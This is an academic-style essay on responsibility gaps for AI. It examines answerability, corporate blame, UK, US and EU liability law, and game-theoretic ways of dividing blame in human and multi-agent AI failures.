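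But knowing about a risk cannot be enough for blame, or every careful motorist would deserve blame for every accident. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because the risk he took seems unreasonable. Negligence therefore depends on a standard of reasonable risk, and for many uses of AI, including the lender's, nobody has settled how many errors are acceptable. Even on the chapter's account, a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that a gap could also arise when several people build parts of an AI tool in a garage. Each may fall short of the conditions for responsibility, and the group may be too loosely organised to count as a responsible agent itself.

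Even if some responsibility gaps remain, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that they need not matter much. Blame helps to prevent harm from recurring and affirms the victim's dignity, but engineers can often prevent a recurrence by repairing the system, and there are other ways to honour a victim, such as a funeral. Da Silva also describes the view of John Danaher, who thinks that some gaps are even desirable, because leaving the choice to a machine when every option does serious harm may spare people a burden they would bear badly.

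A loan refusal is hardly a tragic choice of this kind, and repairs do not happen by themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people with a legitimate excuse have less incentive to prevent the next harm, that victims become less likely to receive compensation, and that a frustrated public may look for a scapegoat. The worry about incentives seems the most serious for an organisation, because a lender that escapes blame for harms it did not foresee has a reason not to try to foresee them.

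### Kiener's case for too much responsibility

There is also a case for the opposite diagnosis, that AI leaves too many responsible people. It comes from Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), who understands responsibility as answerability. He proposes that two conditions are together enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

- The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

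Neither condition requires fault, which is why Kiener calls this "strict" moral answerability. His main example, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child in an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Most people would still be appalled if the driver told the parents that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents may demand that the driver acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care, even if they already know that he was not at fault. His answer can be very short. It can also clear him of blame, whereas under strict liability in law, proof that he took care would make no difference.

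Kiener explains why the driver owes an answer by borrowing an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A reason that someone fails to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but did not should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver did everything his obligation required, but its purpose was to keep people safe and a child died, so answering to the child's parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how people react to such cases, but admits it is not conclusive proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement that the driver stands by or has grounds to revise.

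In an autonomous lorry, software replaces the driver. Engineers wrote the controls, testers simulated unusual conditions, designers chose the warnings, and compliance officers checked the lorry against the rules. Safety consultants estimated the risks, executives set the priorities, and somebody put the lorry on the road. All of them had some obligation to guard against collisions, and anyone whose work contributed to the accident is answerable for it.

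People who contribute to a harm are not excused because others contributed too. In one of Kiener's cases, an engineer has designed a vehicle's software to speed up on a clear road, and the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash, since one person's responsibility does not shrink when more people contribute. The size of a contribution may affect how strong a person's obligation to answer is, and whom the victim should approach first. Someone whose faulty backup system never came into operation is not answerable for the crash, even if the system would have caused it had it run.

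Kiener argues that this creates a dilemma, because no forum can question everyone, but questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that somebody may voluntarily take responsibility, which permits others to hold that person answerable. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about opaque medical AI, believe the responsibility gaps are real but recommend something similar. They want the people concerned to take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. An organisation can make the choice less arbitrary by deciding who will take responsibility before anything goes wrong. For example, the head of lending would have little reason to complain that she was chosen arbitrarily if she accepted this responsibility with the job.

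Many critics will object that Kiener identifies people who can answer for a harm, but nobody to blame for it. He replies that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. If everyone who contributed to a harm reliably answers for it, he does not see why anyone would still need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault.

He seems to be right about the refusals that followed the bank's failure, provided that nobody was careless. Condemning a blameless person would be unjust, the lender can pay compensation without doing so, and there is no careless conduct to deter. His reply works less well when many people have each committed a small fault. If fifty people each gave an honest account of a small lapse, that would still leave Thompson's remainder, the harm that exceeds the sum of those lapses. As Da Silva points out, there can be a gap in blame even when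 there is no gap in answerability.

Kiener's account also does little to ensure that the answers are any good. The driver can satisfy his obligation by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. If the lender's lawyers drafted the same statement for fifty employees, it would tell the applicants almost nothing unless a forum could question the employees.

### Is the gap a new problem?

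Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems, depending on the kind of agency one attributes to AI. Looking for responsible individuals leads to the problem of many hands. The alternative is to accept that a collective can be responsible, which is controversial even for an ordinary firm.

If the gap is only a case of many hands, whether it goes away depends on how many hands is defined, and philosophers define it differently. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats it as a problem of knowledge. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and somebody else had failed to check them. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to decide how far each was. If AI cases are like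 this, there is no gap. But van de Poel and his co-authors define many hands as a situation in which no individual is responsible. On that definition, Llorca Albareda's argument would show that the gap is older than AI, not that it does not exist.

The argument is also less convincing when few people are involved. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. A manufacturer has many employees, so the problem of many hands may recur within the firm. But if a hobbyist built the dog alone, there would be no other contributors and no collective. The question would be whether she was negligent, which depends on whether she should have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might hurt someone.

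### When is accountability "unachievable"?

The argument so far has mostly concerned blame. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that some combinations of people, AI systems and institutions make accountability impossible. They criticise earlier researchers, including Nissenbaum, for treating the barriers to accountability as removable through better standards and audits.

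Nguyen and colleagues searched an academic database for papers about AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable". They screened the 472 results, followed citations, and analysed 15 papers. They then reread 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for another project: 13 with a technical perspective, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. This gave them 20 conditions in nine categories. Two of the conditions came only from the interviews. Practitioners often did not know the standards that applied to their work, and several asserted that nobody can punish an AI system. The team then turned each condition into a question and detected 17 of the 20 in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

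Such a study can show which obstacles researchers and practitioners describe, but not how common they are or that nobody could overcome them. Papers that use the word "unaccountable" are also likely to be more pessimistic than the rest of the literature. An appendix is more helpful on whether the obstacles can be overcome, because it sorts the conditions by what that would take.

| Category | Existing measures would be enough | Someone must change the arrangement | No arrangement would help |
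|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of actors | Many hands in one organisation | Many organisations; AI agents that start others; powerful companies | |
| Sanctions | | The unexamined belief that nobody can sanction AI | AI lacks what legal personhood presupposes; AI is not a natural person |
| Regulation | | Unclear rules; staff who do not know the standards | Missing or fragmented rules |
| Ambiguity | Opaque systems | Causes that nobody can trace | |
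| Moral incapacity | | | AI lacks capacities such as remorse |
| Time | | AI that outpaces its overseers; oversight that decays | |
| Displacement | Responsibility without authority; also shifting blame, deferring to AI and treating it as human, where better design is enough | The same last three, where contracts, workplace norms or social habits sustain them | |
| Ideology | | Claims that AI is inevitable or ungovernable | |
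| Economics | | Profit ahead of accountability | |

The condition most specific to recent AI is that agents can start other agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If the lender gave an agent the job of reviewing applications, that agent might start a second to collect employment records, which might start a third to interpret them. The chain could grow faster than anyone at the lender could trace it. Nguyen and colleagues consider this condition one that people could in principle overcome by setting up new ways to register agents and record what they do. There is little evidence that it already prevents accountability in practice, since the team found it in only four passages of the interviews.

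The word "unachievable" is therefore weaker than it first seems. The paper states that "no effort within a persisting configuration can achieve accountability", which means that accountability is unachievable unless the arrangement changes, and some of the changes are small. If nobody at the lender is answerable for the model, accountability is impossible until the board gives somebody the job. Nguyen and colleagues agree that existing measures would be enough in that case.

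Only three conditions fall wholly in the last column, and they all concern the AI system itself. They are good reasons not to treat the system as the accountable actor, a point Matthias and Sparrow had already built into their argument, but they do not rule out a person or firm as the actor instead. One interviewee compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner. Nguyen and colleagues say that governance can only "relocate or contain" accountability in such cases, for instance by making people liable regardless of fault. But accountability in Bovens's sense does not require the actor to be blameworthy or the machine to feel remorse, so a regulator can still hold the lender to account for the refusals. The fourth entry in that column, missing or fragmented rules, looks out of place, since legislators can write rules and governments can agree on them.

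The stronger claim still has some merit, because the lender and its applicants cannot make all the necessary changes themselves. The lender can assign responsibility to its own staff, but it cannot force a dominant supplier to accept liability or make other firms use a register of AI agents. A refused applicant can change even less, so accountability may be out of their reach, although a legislature could make it possible. In the meantime, the lender still decides whether to use the agents, and it can be held accountable for that decision if it uses them knowing that nobody can trace what they do.

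## Can a firm be responsible when no single employee is?

Under what Bovens calls the corporate strategy, a regulator can fine the lender for using AI agents that nobody can trace. If a company can also deserve blame, it may be responsible for Thompson's remainder, the harm left over after every employee has taken responsibility for a fair share. The best-known argument that groups can be responsible in their own right comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and it starts from a puzzle about voting.

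### A release that nobody wanted

Suppose a scientist, an engineer and a lawyer make up the developer's board. The board may release a model only if the model's capabilities are safe, the safeguards against misuse work, and the monitoring catches failures. The members vote on each condition separately, and the board releases the model if all three conditions pass.

| | Capabilities safe? | Safeguards hold? | Monitoring works? | Would release? |
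|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member thinks a different condition fails, so each would refuse to release the model. But every condition passes by two votes to one, so under its rule the board releases it.

If the board instead voted directly on release, it would refuse unanimously, but it could not name a condition that a majority thought the model had failed. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose a procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every question in the same way from their opinions on that question. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers to linked questions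 like the board's. A group that insists on consistency must relax one of these requirements, and it may then reach a conclusion that its members reject.

Such conflicts may not be rare. All three conditions pass in 64 possible patterns of votes. In 42 of these, at least two members would refuse release, and in six, all three would. Real board members look at the same evidence, so they probably agree more often than they would if every pattern were equally likely. But a board that never asks its members for their overall opinions won't find out when they disagree with the result.

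In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that one cannot always work out a group's view on a question from its members' views. They regard a group as an agent if it forms consistent judgements, has goals and acts on both. Such a group consists only of its members and the way they have organised themselves.

The example proves that a board can decide something no member favours, but not that the members are blameless. All three could see the votes, and any of them could have asked the others to hold the model back. If the safeguards later fail, an inquiry can ask whether the scientist and the lawyer examined them carefully before voting that they would work. Blaming individuals leaves some responsibility unaccounted for only if the members had good reasons for their votes and for trusting the rule.

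A forum could also ask the people who adopted the board's rule to justify the mistakes it adds. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When all three conditions hold, voting on the conditions releases the model about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a direct vote on release. When exactly one condition fails, the figures are about 8 per cent and 4.5 per cent. A developer that adopted the board's rule in order to release more models would therefore nearly double its chance of releasing a model that fails one condition.

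### Pettit's case for blaming the company

A dog is an agent too, so agency alone does not make a company responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit sets three conditions, which he applies to people and groups alike:

- The agent faces a choice in which something good or bad is at stake.
- It can judge which option is better.
- It has enough control to act on that judgement.

The developer's board meets the first two conditions, because a release can hurt people and the board can vote on whether the danger is acceptable. Control is harder to establish, since a company acts only through its staff. If an engineer presses the button that releases the model, she seems to be the one in control.

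Pettit answers with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. One particular molecule may crack the glass, but the boiling makes it almost certain that some molecule will. A company's procedures can likewise ensure that somebody releases an AI model, whoever is on duty. Both the company and the engineer who releases the model can be responsible, because the engineer controls her own decision to release it while the company controls whether anyone does.

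One of Pettit's real cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where the official inquiry found that the "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Pettit thinks each individual might have had some excuse while the company, whose procedures were so poor, had none. He also gives a practical reason for blaming companies. If only individuals could be responsible, people could form a company to do something harmful and profitable, and divide the work so that none of them deserved much blame.

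He also thinks that blame can help a company become fit to be held responsible. Parents sometimes treat teenagers as more responsible than they are, and the teenagers become more responsible as a result. Likewise, a lender that expects blame for wrongful refusals has a reason to set up a procedure for noticing them.

This is less promising where software does most of the work. In *Find the Gap*, Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant point out that people in heavily automated systems rarely have roles that expose them to the demands of those the system harms. The lender's board may want to treat applicants well, but applicants' complaints never reach anyone who could act on them. Not knowing about the complaints would be a poor excuse, because the lender designed the arrangement that kept it ignorant, much as the driver with epilepsy chose to drive.

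### Is there anyone there to blame?

Many philosophers deny that a firm itself can be responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to methodological individualism, the view that facts about individuals can in principle explain everything that groups do. On this view, saying that the lender acted wrongly is shorthand for saying that some of its people did. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*, Manuel Velasquez (1983) argued that an agent is responsible for an act only if it forms the intention and carries it out with its own body. A company has no body, so its employees carry out its plans.

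Velasquez's requirement seems too strict, because a person who hires a killer is responsible for the murder. He could reply that this person at least has a mind, whereas a company feels neither guilt nor shame. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela and his co-author grant that groups lack feelings and have mental states only in a functional sense, but they hold that a group that acts intentionally can be morally responsible for what it does. This is plausible if blame is mainly meant to get the offender to recognise a wrong, repair it and change. A company can do all three, but this won't convince anyone who thinks that blame must be able to hurt the offender.

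If a company can be responsible without feeling anything, because it can form judgements and act on them, an AI system might eventually qualify too. John Danaher reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that List has argued for something close to this, that some AI systems should be treated like group agents, with a kind of moral and legal responsibility. Anyone who wants to blame the lender but never its model needs to identify a difference between them. One possible difference is that the lender has money to pay compensation and includes people who care what happens to it. But that is a clearer reason to make the lender compensate people than to consider it guilty.

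### Who bears the punishment?

Thompson's complaint that the cost of a fine may fall on people who did nothing wrong is also a strong objection to treating a fine as what the guilty deserve. Defenders of corporate punishment reply that punishing a person also harms innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and that shareholders knowingly accept the risk of losses in return for profits. This reply works for shareholders but not for loan officers, who may lose their jobs and never received the profits. A court could spare them some of the burden by instead ordering the lender to reopen every refusal that involved an employment gap and to stop using the model in the meantime. This would also help the applicants more than a payment to the treasury would.

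Critics also fear that blaming the company lets individuals off. For example, a product manager who knowingly released a faulty model could escape blame if only the developer is held responsible. Pettit answers that corporate responsibility adds to individual responsibility and does not replace it. His argument allows a regulator to pursue both, and some rules already require companies to allocate responsibilities among their people. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one example, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). In practice, regulators may not pursue both, since settling with the company is often the cheaper way to close a case.

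Focusing on individuals can also miss part of what went wrong. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* gives the infected blood scandal in Britain's health service as an example. Doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes in treatment, licensing and risk assessment, and failed to investigate. Many of them deserve to be held responsible for their part, but a list of their faults could miss what the official report called "systemic" failure. Disciplining only those people could have left their successors with the same procedures.

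Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) apply this thought to language models in *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*. They argue that these models worsen the problem of many hands, and that an organisation will assign responsibility more fairly if it considers many agents, levels and interactions together. Suppose a loan officer sends an applicant a letter, drafted by a language model, that gives a false reason for refusing her loan. An investigator who looked only at the officer would blame him for not checking the letter. But his manager may expect eighty letters a day, and the lender may have told staff that the model was reliable. The company's policy then helped to produce the officer's carelessness, so the two should not be treated as separate faults. This approach gives an investigator a better idea of where to look, although it does not determine how much blame each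 party deserves.

### How the law reaches a company

Courts have held companies liable for centuries without agreeing on whether companies have minds. They mostly treat what employees did or knew as the company's own acts or knowledge, or judge the product rather than anyone's conduct.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs, and the victim does not always have to identify the employee. In the English case *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man was treated in hospital for two stiff fingers and was left with a useless hand. He could not show which member of staff had been careless, but the Court of Appeal held that the hospital was responsible for all of them and had not explained how the injury could have happened without negligence.

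An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee commits a wrong that is closely enough connected with their work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of spite. An AI system is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law. If the lender's retrained model turns away a bank's customers and no person was careless, there is therefore no employee's wrong for which the lender could be vicariously liable. The customers could instead argue that the lender breached a duty of its own, for example by having no alarm for sudden changes in refusals.

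Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and English courts traditionally looked for it in the few people who direct a company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a price it did not honour, because its manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco, holding that a shop manager was too junior for his failure to count as the company's. This approach favours large organisations, because the directors of a supermarket chain may never learn of a failure in one shop, whereas the owner of a corner shop both runs the company and checks the shelves.

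The prosecution of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*'s operator failed in 1990 for a similar reason. Prosecutors could not show that any sufficiently senior person was guilty of manslaughter, so they could not convict the company either. Parliament has since made it easier to convict companies. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company can be convicted if the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of a gross failure of care. A 2023 statute made companies guilty of fraud and other economic crimes that their senior managers commit while acting within their authority. At the lender, the head of lending would probably count as a senior manager, but the data team would not.

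Some American courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court upheld the conviction and also found evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

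This collective-knowledge doctrine resembles the board vote, since the company can know something that no employee knows. The lender's data team knew how it had coded employment gaps, and the head of lending knew she had set the cut-off at a 10 per cent risk. Together, these facts implied that the lender would refuse many reliable borrowers. But nobody had put them together, and it seems unfair to treat such a company like one that saw the result and carried on. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this objection in 2010, when it refused to let the government combine different employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly committed fraud. In the *Herald* case, English judges had already declined to add up different people's faults. The doctrine is more defensible as a way of showing that a company failed to bring its information together, which is a fault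 of organisation.

Product liability avoids these questions about minds because the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Some victims may still have nobody to sue. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* distinguishes situations in which no actor is liable, the wrong actor is liable, or the responsible party escapes liability when several actors or sets of rules are involved. It argues that the usual rules may leave such gaps because they assign the whole liability to one or a few actors, although many people and firms influenced the outcome.

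### Europe's two directives

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that consumers in the European Union have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, and that the EU updated the rules in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones.

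The directive deals with several difficulties that many hands create. A company that sells another firm's system under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside it. Each is liable to the victim for the whole damage, and they must settle their shares between themselves. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided the claimant shows this is likely. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise from its later updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

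These rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. They do not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this limit with JPMorgan, a bank that leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The directive does not help the refused applicant, because her loss is a loan she did not get and discrimination alone does not count as damage.

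A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. She would still have had to prove that the lender broke a relevant duty, but the court could then, in some circumstances, have presumed that the breach led to the refusal. Whether she could recover her kind of loss would have depended on national law.

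The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets authorities fine them. It gives injured people no general right to compensation.

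Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a new law to also cover the development and testing of AI. This would fill a different gap, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover a system that its developer has never put on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised this question of harm before commercial release. If such an agent damages someone's computers during a test, the victim must for now rely on national law and, in most cases, prove that somebody at the developer was at fault.

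## Can blame be divided among the people involved by calculation?

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves them to settle their shares among themselves. An organisation faces a similar task when it decides how much each employee contributed to a failure. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for this, some borrowed from game theory. The formulas define precisely how one person's contribution depends on everyone else's, but people still have to choose the inputs.

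### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

The obvious test of whether someone caused a harm is to ask whether it would have happened without them. This test fails when people did more than enough between them. If the eleven members of a board vote unanimously to release a model, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the release. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask instead how close each person came to making the difference. Someone who contributed to an outcome has a degree of responsibility of

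1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's act decides the outcome. After a vote of 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch sides before one member's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. After a vote of 6 to 5, each of the six winners could have reversed the result alone. For them k is 0 and the degree is 1. (The same goes for each yes vote on the developer's three-member board, where every condition passed by two votes to one.) According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, people's own judgements of responsibility follow roughly this pattern.

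The other common measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add when people join a group one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a faulty model will harm a customer if an engineer skips a safety test and either a manager or a director signs the release. The engineer skips the test, and both the manager and the director sign. Running the test would have prevented the harm, so the engineer's degree of responsibility is 1. The manager's refusal would have prevented it only if the director had also refused. His k is therefore 1 and his degree is 1/2, and the same is true of the director.

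Each person's Shapley share is the fraction of possible orders in which their failure completes the conditions for harm, when the three failures are added one at a time. There are six orders. The engineer's failure completes the conditions in the four where at least one signature comes before it. In the other two, her failure comes first and the next person's failure completes them. That person is the manager in one order and the director in the other. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the engineer and 1/6 each for the manager and the director.

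The degrees add up to 2. This is not a mistake, because each degree measures how far a single act was from being decisive, and several acts can be decisive at once. After the 6 to 5 vote, the degrees add up to 6. Shapley shares, however, always add up to the whole because exactly one person completes the harm in each order. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that degrees are meant for comparing different situations, while a Shapley-based value compares people within one situation.

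Both measures have an awkward feature for anyone running a large organisation. Suppose ten people sign the release instead of two, and any one signature would still be enough.

| | Degree, two signatories | Shapley share, two signatories | Degree, ten signatories | Shapley share, ten signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 10/11 |
| Each signatory | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/110 |

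The manager has behaved no better, but his share has fallen from about 17 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A manager who expected his firm to use either formula would have a good reason to collect more signatures.

### Groups that could have acted together

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from the case of a hundred fishermen who live by a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would change nothing, and overfishes too. Judged individually, each fisherman has a blameworthiness close to zero, although the group is plainly to blame.

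Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the group's blameworthiness by how much its members could have reduced the chance of the harm by coordinating, discounted by how difficult coordination would have been. If the fishermen had no common language, the group is hardly blameworthy. If they could easily have agreed on fines, it is very blameworthy. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blameworthiness using the Shapley value, the only method that distributes all of the blame, ignores people's names, and never gives someone less blame for contributing more to the blameworthiness of every possible group.

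In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that all of them want passed. Some members would benefit from voting no as long as it passes anyway. Five vote no, and it fails. One of the five believes that each of her six colleagues has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believes that any member can lobby the committee at a cost of 100, and that each lobbyist raises everyone's chance of voting yes by five percentage points. On these beliefs, the bill's chance of passing without her vote would rise from about 54 per cent to nearly 100 if all seven lobbied. Friedenberg and Halpern vary her case as follows.

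| Member's beliefs, costs or vote | Committee's blameworthiness | Member's own |
|---|---|---|
| As described; changing her own vote would cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Each lobbyist adds only three percentage points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Colleagues have only a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

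Even the member who voted yes gets a little blame, presumably because she could have lobbied the others. It is more troubling that two people who cast the same vote can get such different amounts of blame because one was more pessimistic about her colleagues. Friedenberg and Halpern allow a forum to use the beliefs that a reasonable person would have had, but the forum must then decide what those beliefs were.

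The costs in the formula need the same scrutiny. If a lender keeps its data team and its lending department apart, they find it harder to coordinate, so the formula makes both less blameworthy for failing to notice the error over employment gaps. That seems right for the staff, but not for whoever separated them.

### Blame over a series of decisions

Blame is also harder to divide when people respond to each other over time, as they usually do in organisations. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines the total blame as the gap between the best result a team could have achieved and its actual result. It shows that using the Shapley value to divide this total can give someone more blame for doing better.

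A small example shows how. A lender's data team is careless, and a risk analyst can check its records lightly or thoroughly. Thorough checks catch some errors but delay loans. Score the lender's performance out of 10:

| | Light checks | Thorough checks |
|---|---|---|
| Careless data team | 3 | 4 |
| Careful data team | 10 | 6 |

Under the formula, the analyst receives more blame if she adapts to her colleagues' carelessness. Because the data team is careless, she should check thoroughly, which leaves a shortfall of 6 points. She could not have reduced it alone, but if the data team had first become careful, she could have reduced it by 4 points by switching to light checks. Averaging 0 and 4 gives her 2 points of blame. If she had checked lightly, the shortfall would have been 7 points. She could have reduced it by 1 point alone, but not at all once the data team was careful, so her blame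 would have been only 0.5 points.

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can avoid discouraging thorough checks while also distributing all of the blame, treating equal contributors equally and giving none to people who made no difference. Their own method gives up the requirement to distribute all of the blame. This is probably the best choice for an organisation that wants people to improve, since discouraging thorough checks does more damage than leaving some blame unassigned.

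They also considered what to do when nobody knows exactly how each person behaved. Their "Blackstone consistency" requires that missing information never increase anyone's blame. It is named after the jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, working from a best guess typically gave an agent too much blame. The method that met the Blackstone requirement never did, but it assigned less blame overall as uncertainty grew. In a real firm, this method would also favour a team that kept poor records.

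### Failures in teams of AI agents

Engineers now face this problem in teams of AI agents where, for example, one agent plans a task, others carry it out and another checks the result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such teams. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the task succeed. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. At best, the language models they tested identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

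The models may not have been entirely at fault, because the human experts who supplied the answers were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that they thought had helped to cause a failure, in 289 cases. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Language models' answers matched the experts' combined ranking far better than chance.

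Researchers can be sure which error caused a failure if they insert the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each created by inserting an error that made a successful run fail. These runs are a good test of whether a tool can find a known fault, but they cannot show that ordinary failures have a single cause.

Another approach, used in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), is to have an agent repeat a step and everything after it many times and measure how often the bad result recurs. If two steps cause a failure only in combination, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible and their effects add up to about twice the harm. In an artificial case with two such steps, Shapley values divided a total effect of 0.91 almost equally between them, at 0.44 and 0.45.

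Engineers can use these methods to find what to repair, but accountability also requires a forum to know who was supposed to prevent the failure. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) therefore adds duties to the calculation. For each participant, it reports separately whether the participant had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how serious the harm was. Du and Chen tested this on teams solving mathematics problems, in which one agent had a duty to combine the others' answers correctly. Between 95 and 98 per cent of the failures involved both an agent that made an error and the agent that should have stopped it, so a method that identifies only one culprit would miss one of them. When Du and Chen simulated accidents with no culprit, the language models they used as judges always blamed somebody, even though the instructions offered "none" as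 an answer.

### Who decides what goes into the calculation?

In the case of the faulty release, suppose that the manager signed at nine, the release went out immediately, and the director signed at ten. If the causal model records only who signed, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose signature triggered the release, the manager has a degree of 1 and the director 0. Chockler and Halpern show this with two people throwing rocks at a bottle, and add that excluding unrealistic cases can change the result again. Here, the manager's degree returns to 1/2 if the model excludes the case in which he declines, the director signs, and the release still does not go out. The manager's degree therefore depends on the choice of model even when the facts are the same, and his lawyer could argue for a model that gives him 1/2.

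A causal model can also leave people out. Suppose that the engineer would have run the test if the chief executive had not set an impossible deadline. Adding the deadline as a fourth necessary failure gives the chief executive a Shapley share of 5/12 and reduces the engineer's from 2/3 to 5/12. Failures to act are especially easy to miss. Du and Chen re-examined the failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected, and found that in 58.7 per cent of them an agent with a checking or coordinating role had stayed silent through the decisive error but was not named as the culprit.

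Even a complete causal model does not measure fault. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ignores intentions, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. They define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and none of them knows who has the only live bullet, the man who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. But a doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-known side effects gets no blame on this definition, unless a court substitutes what he should have known for what he believed.

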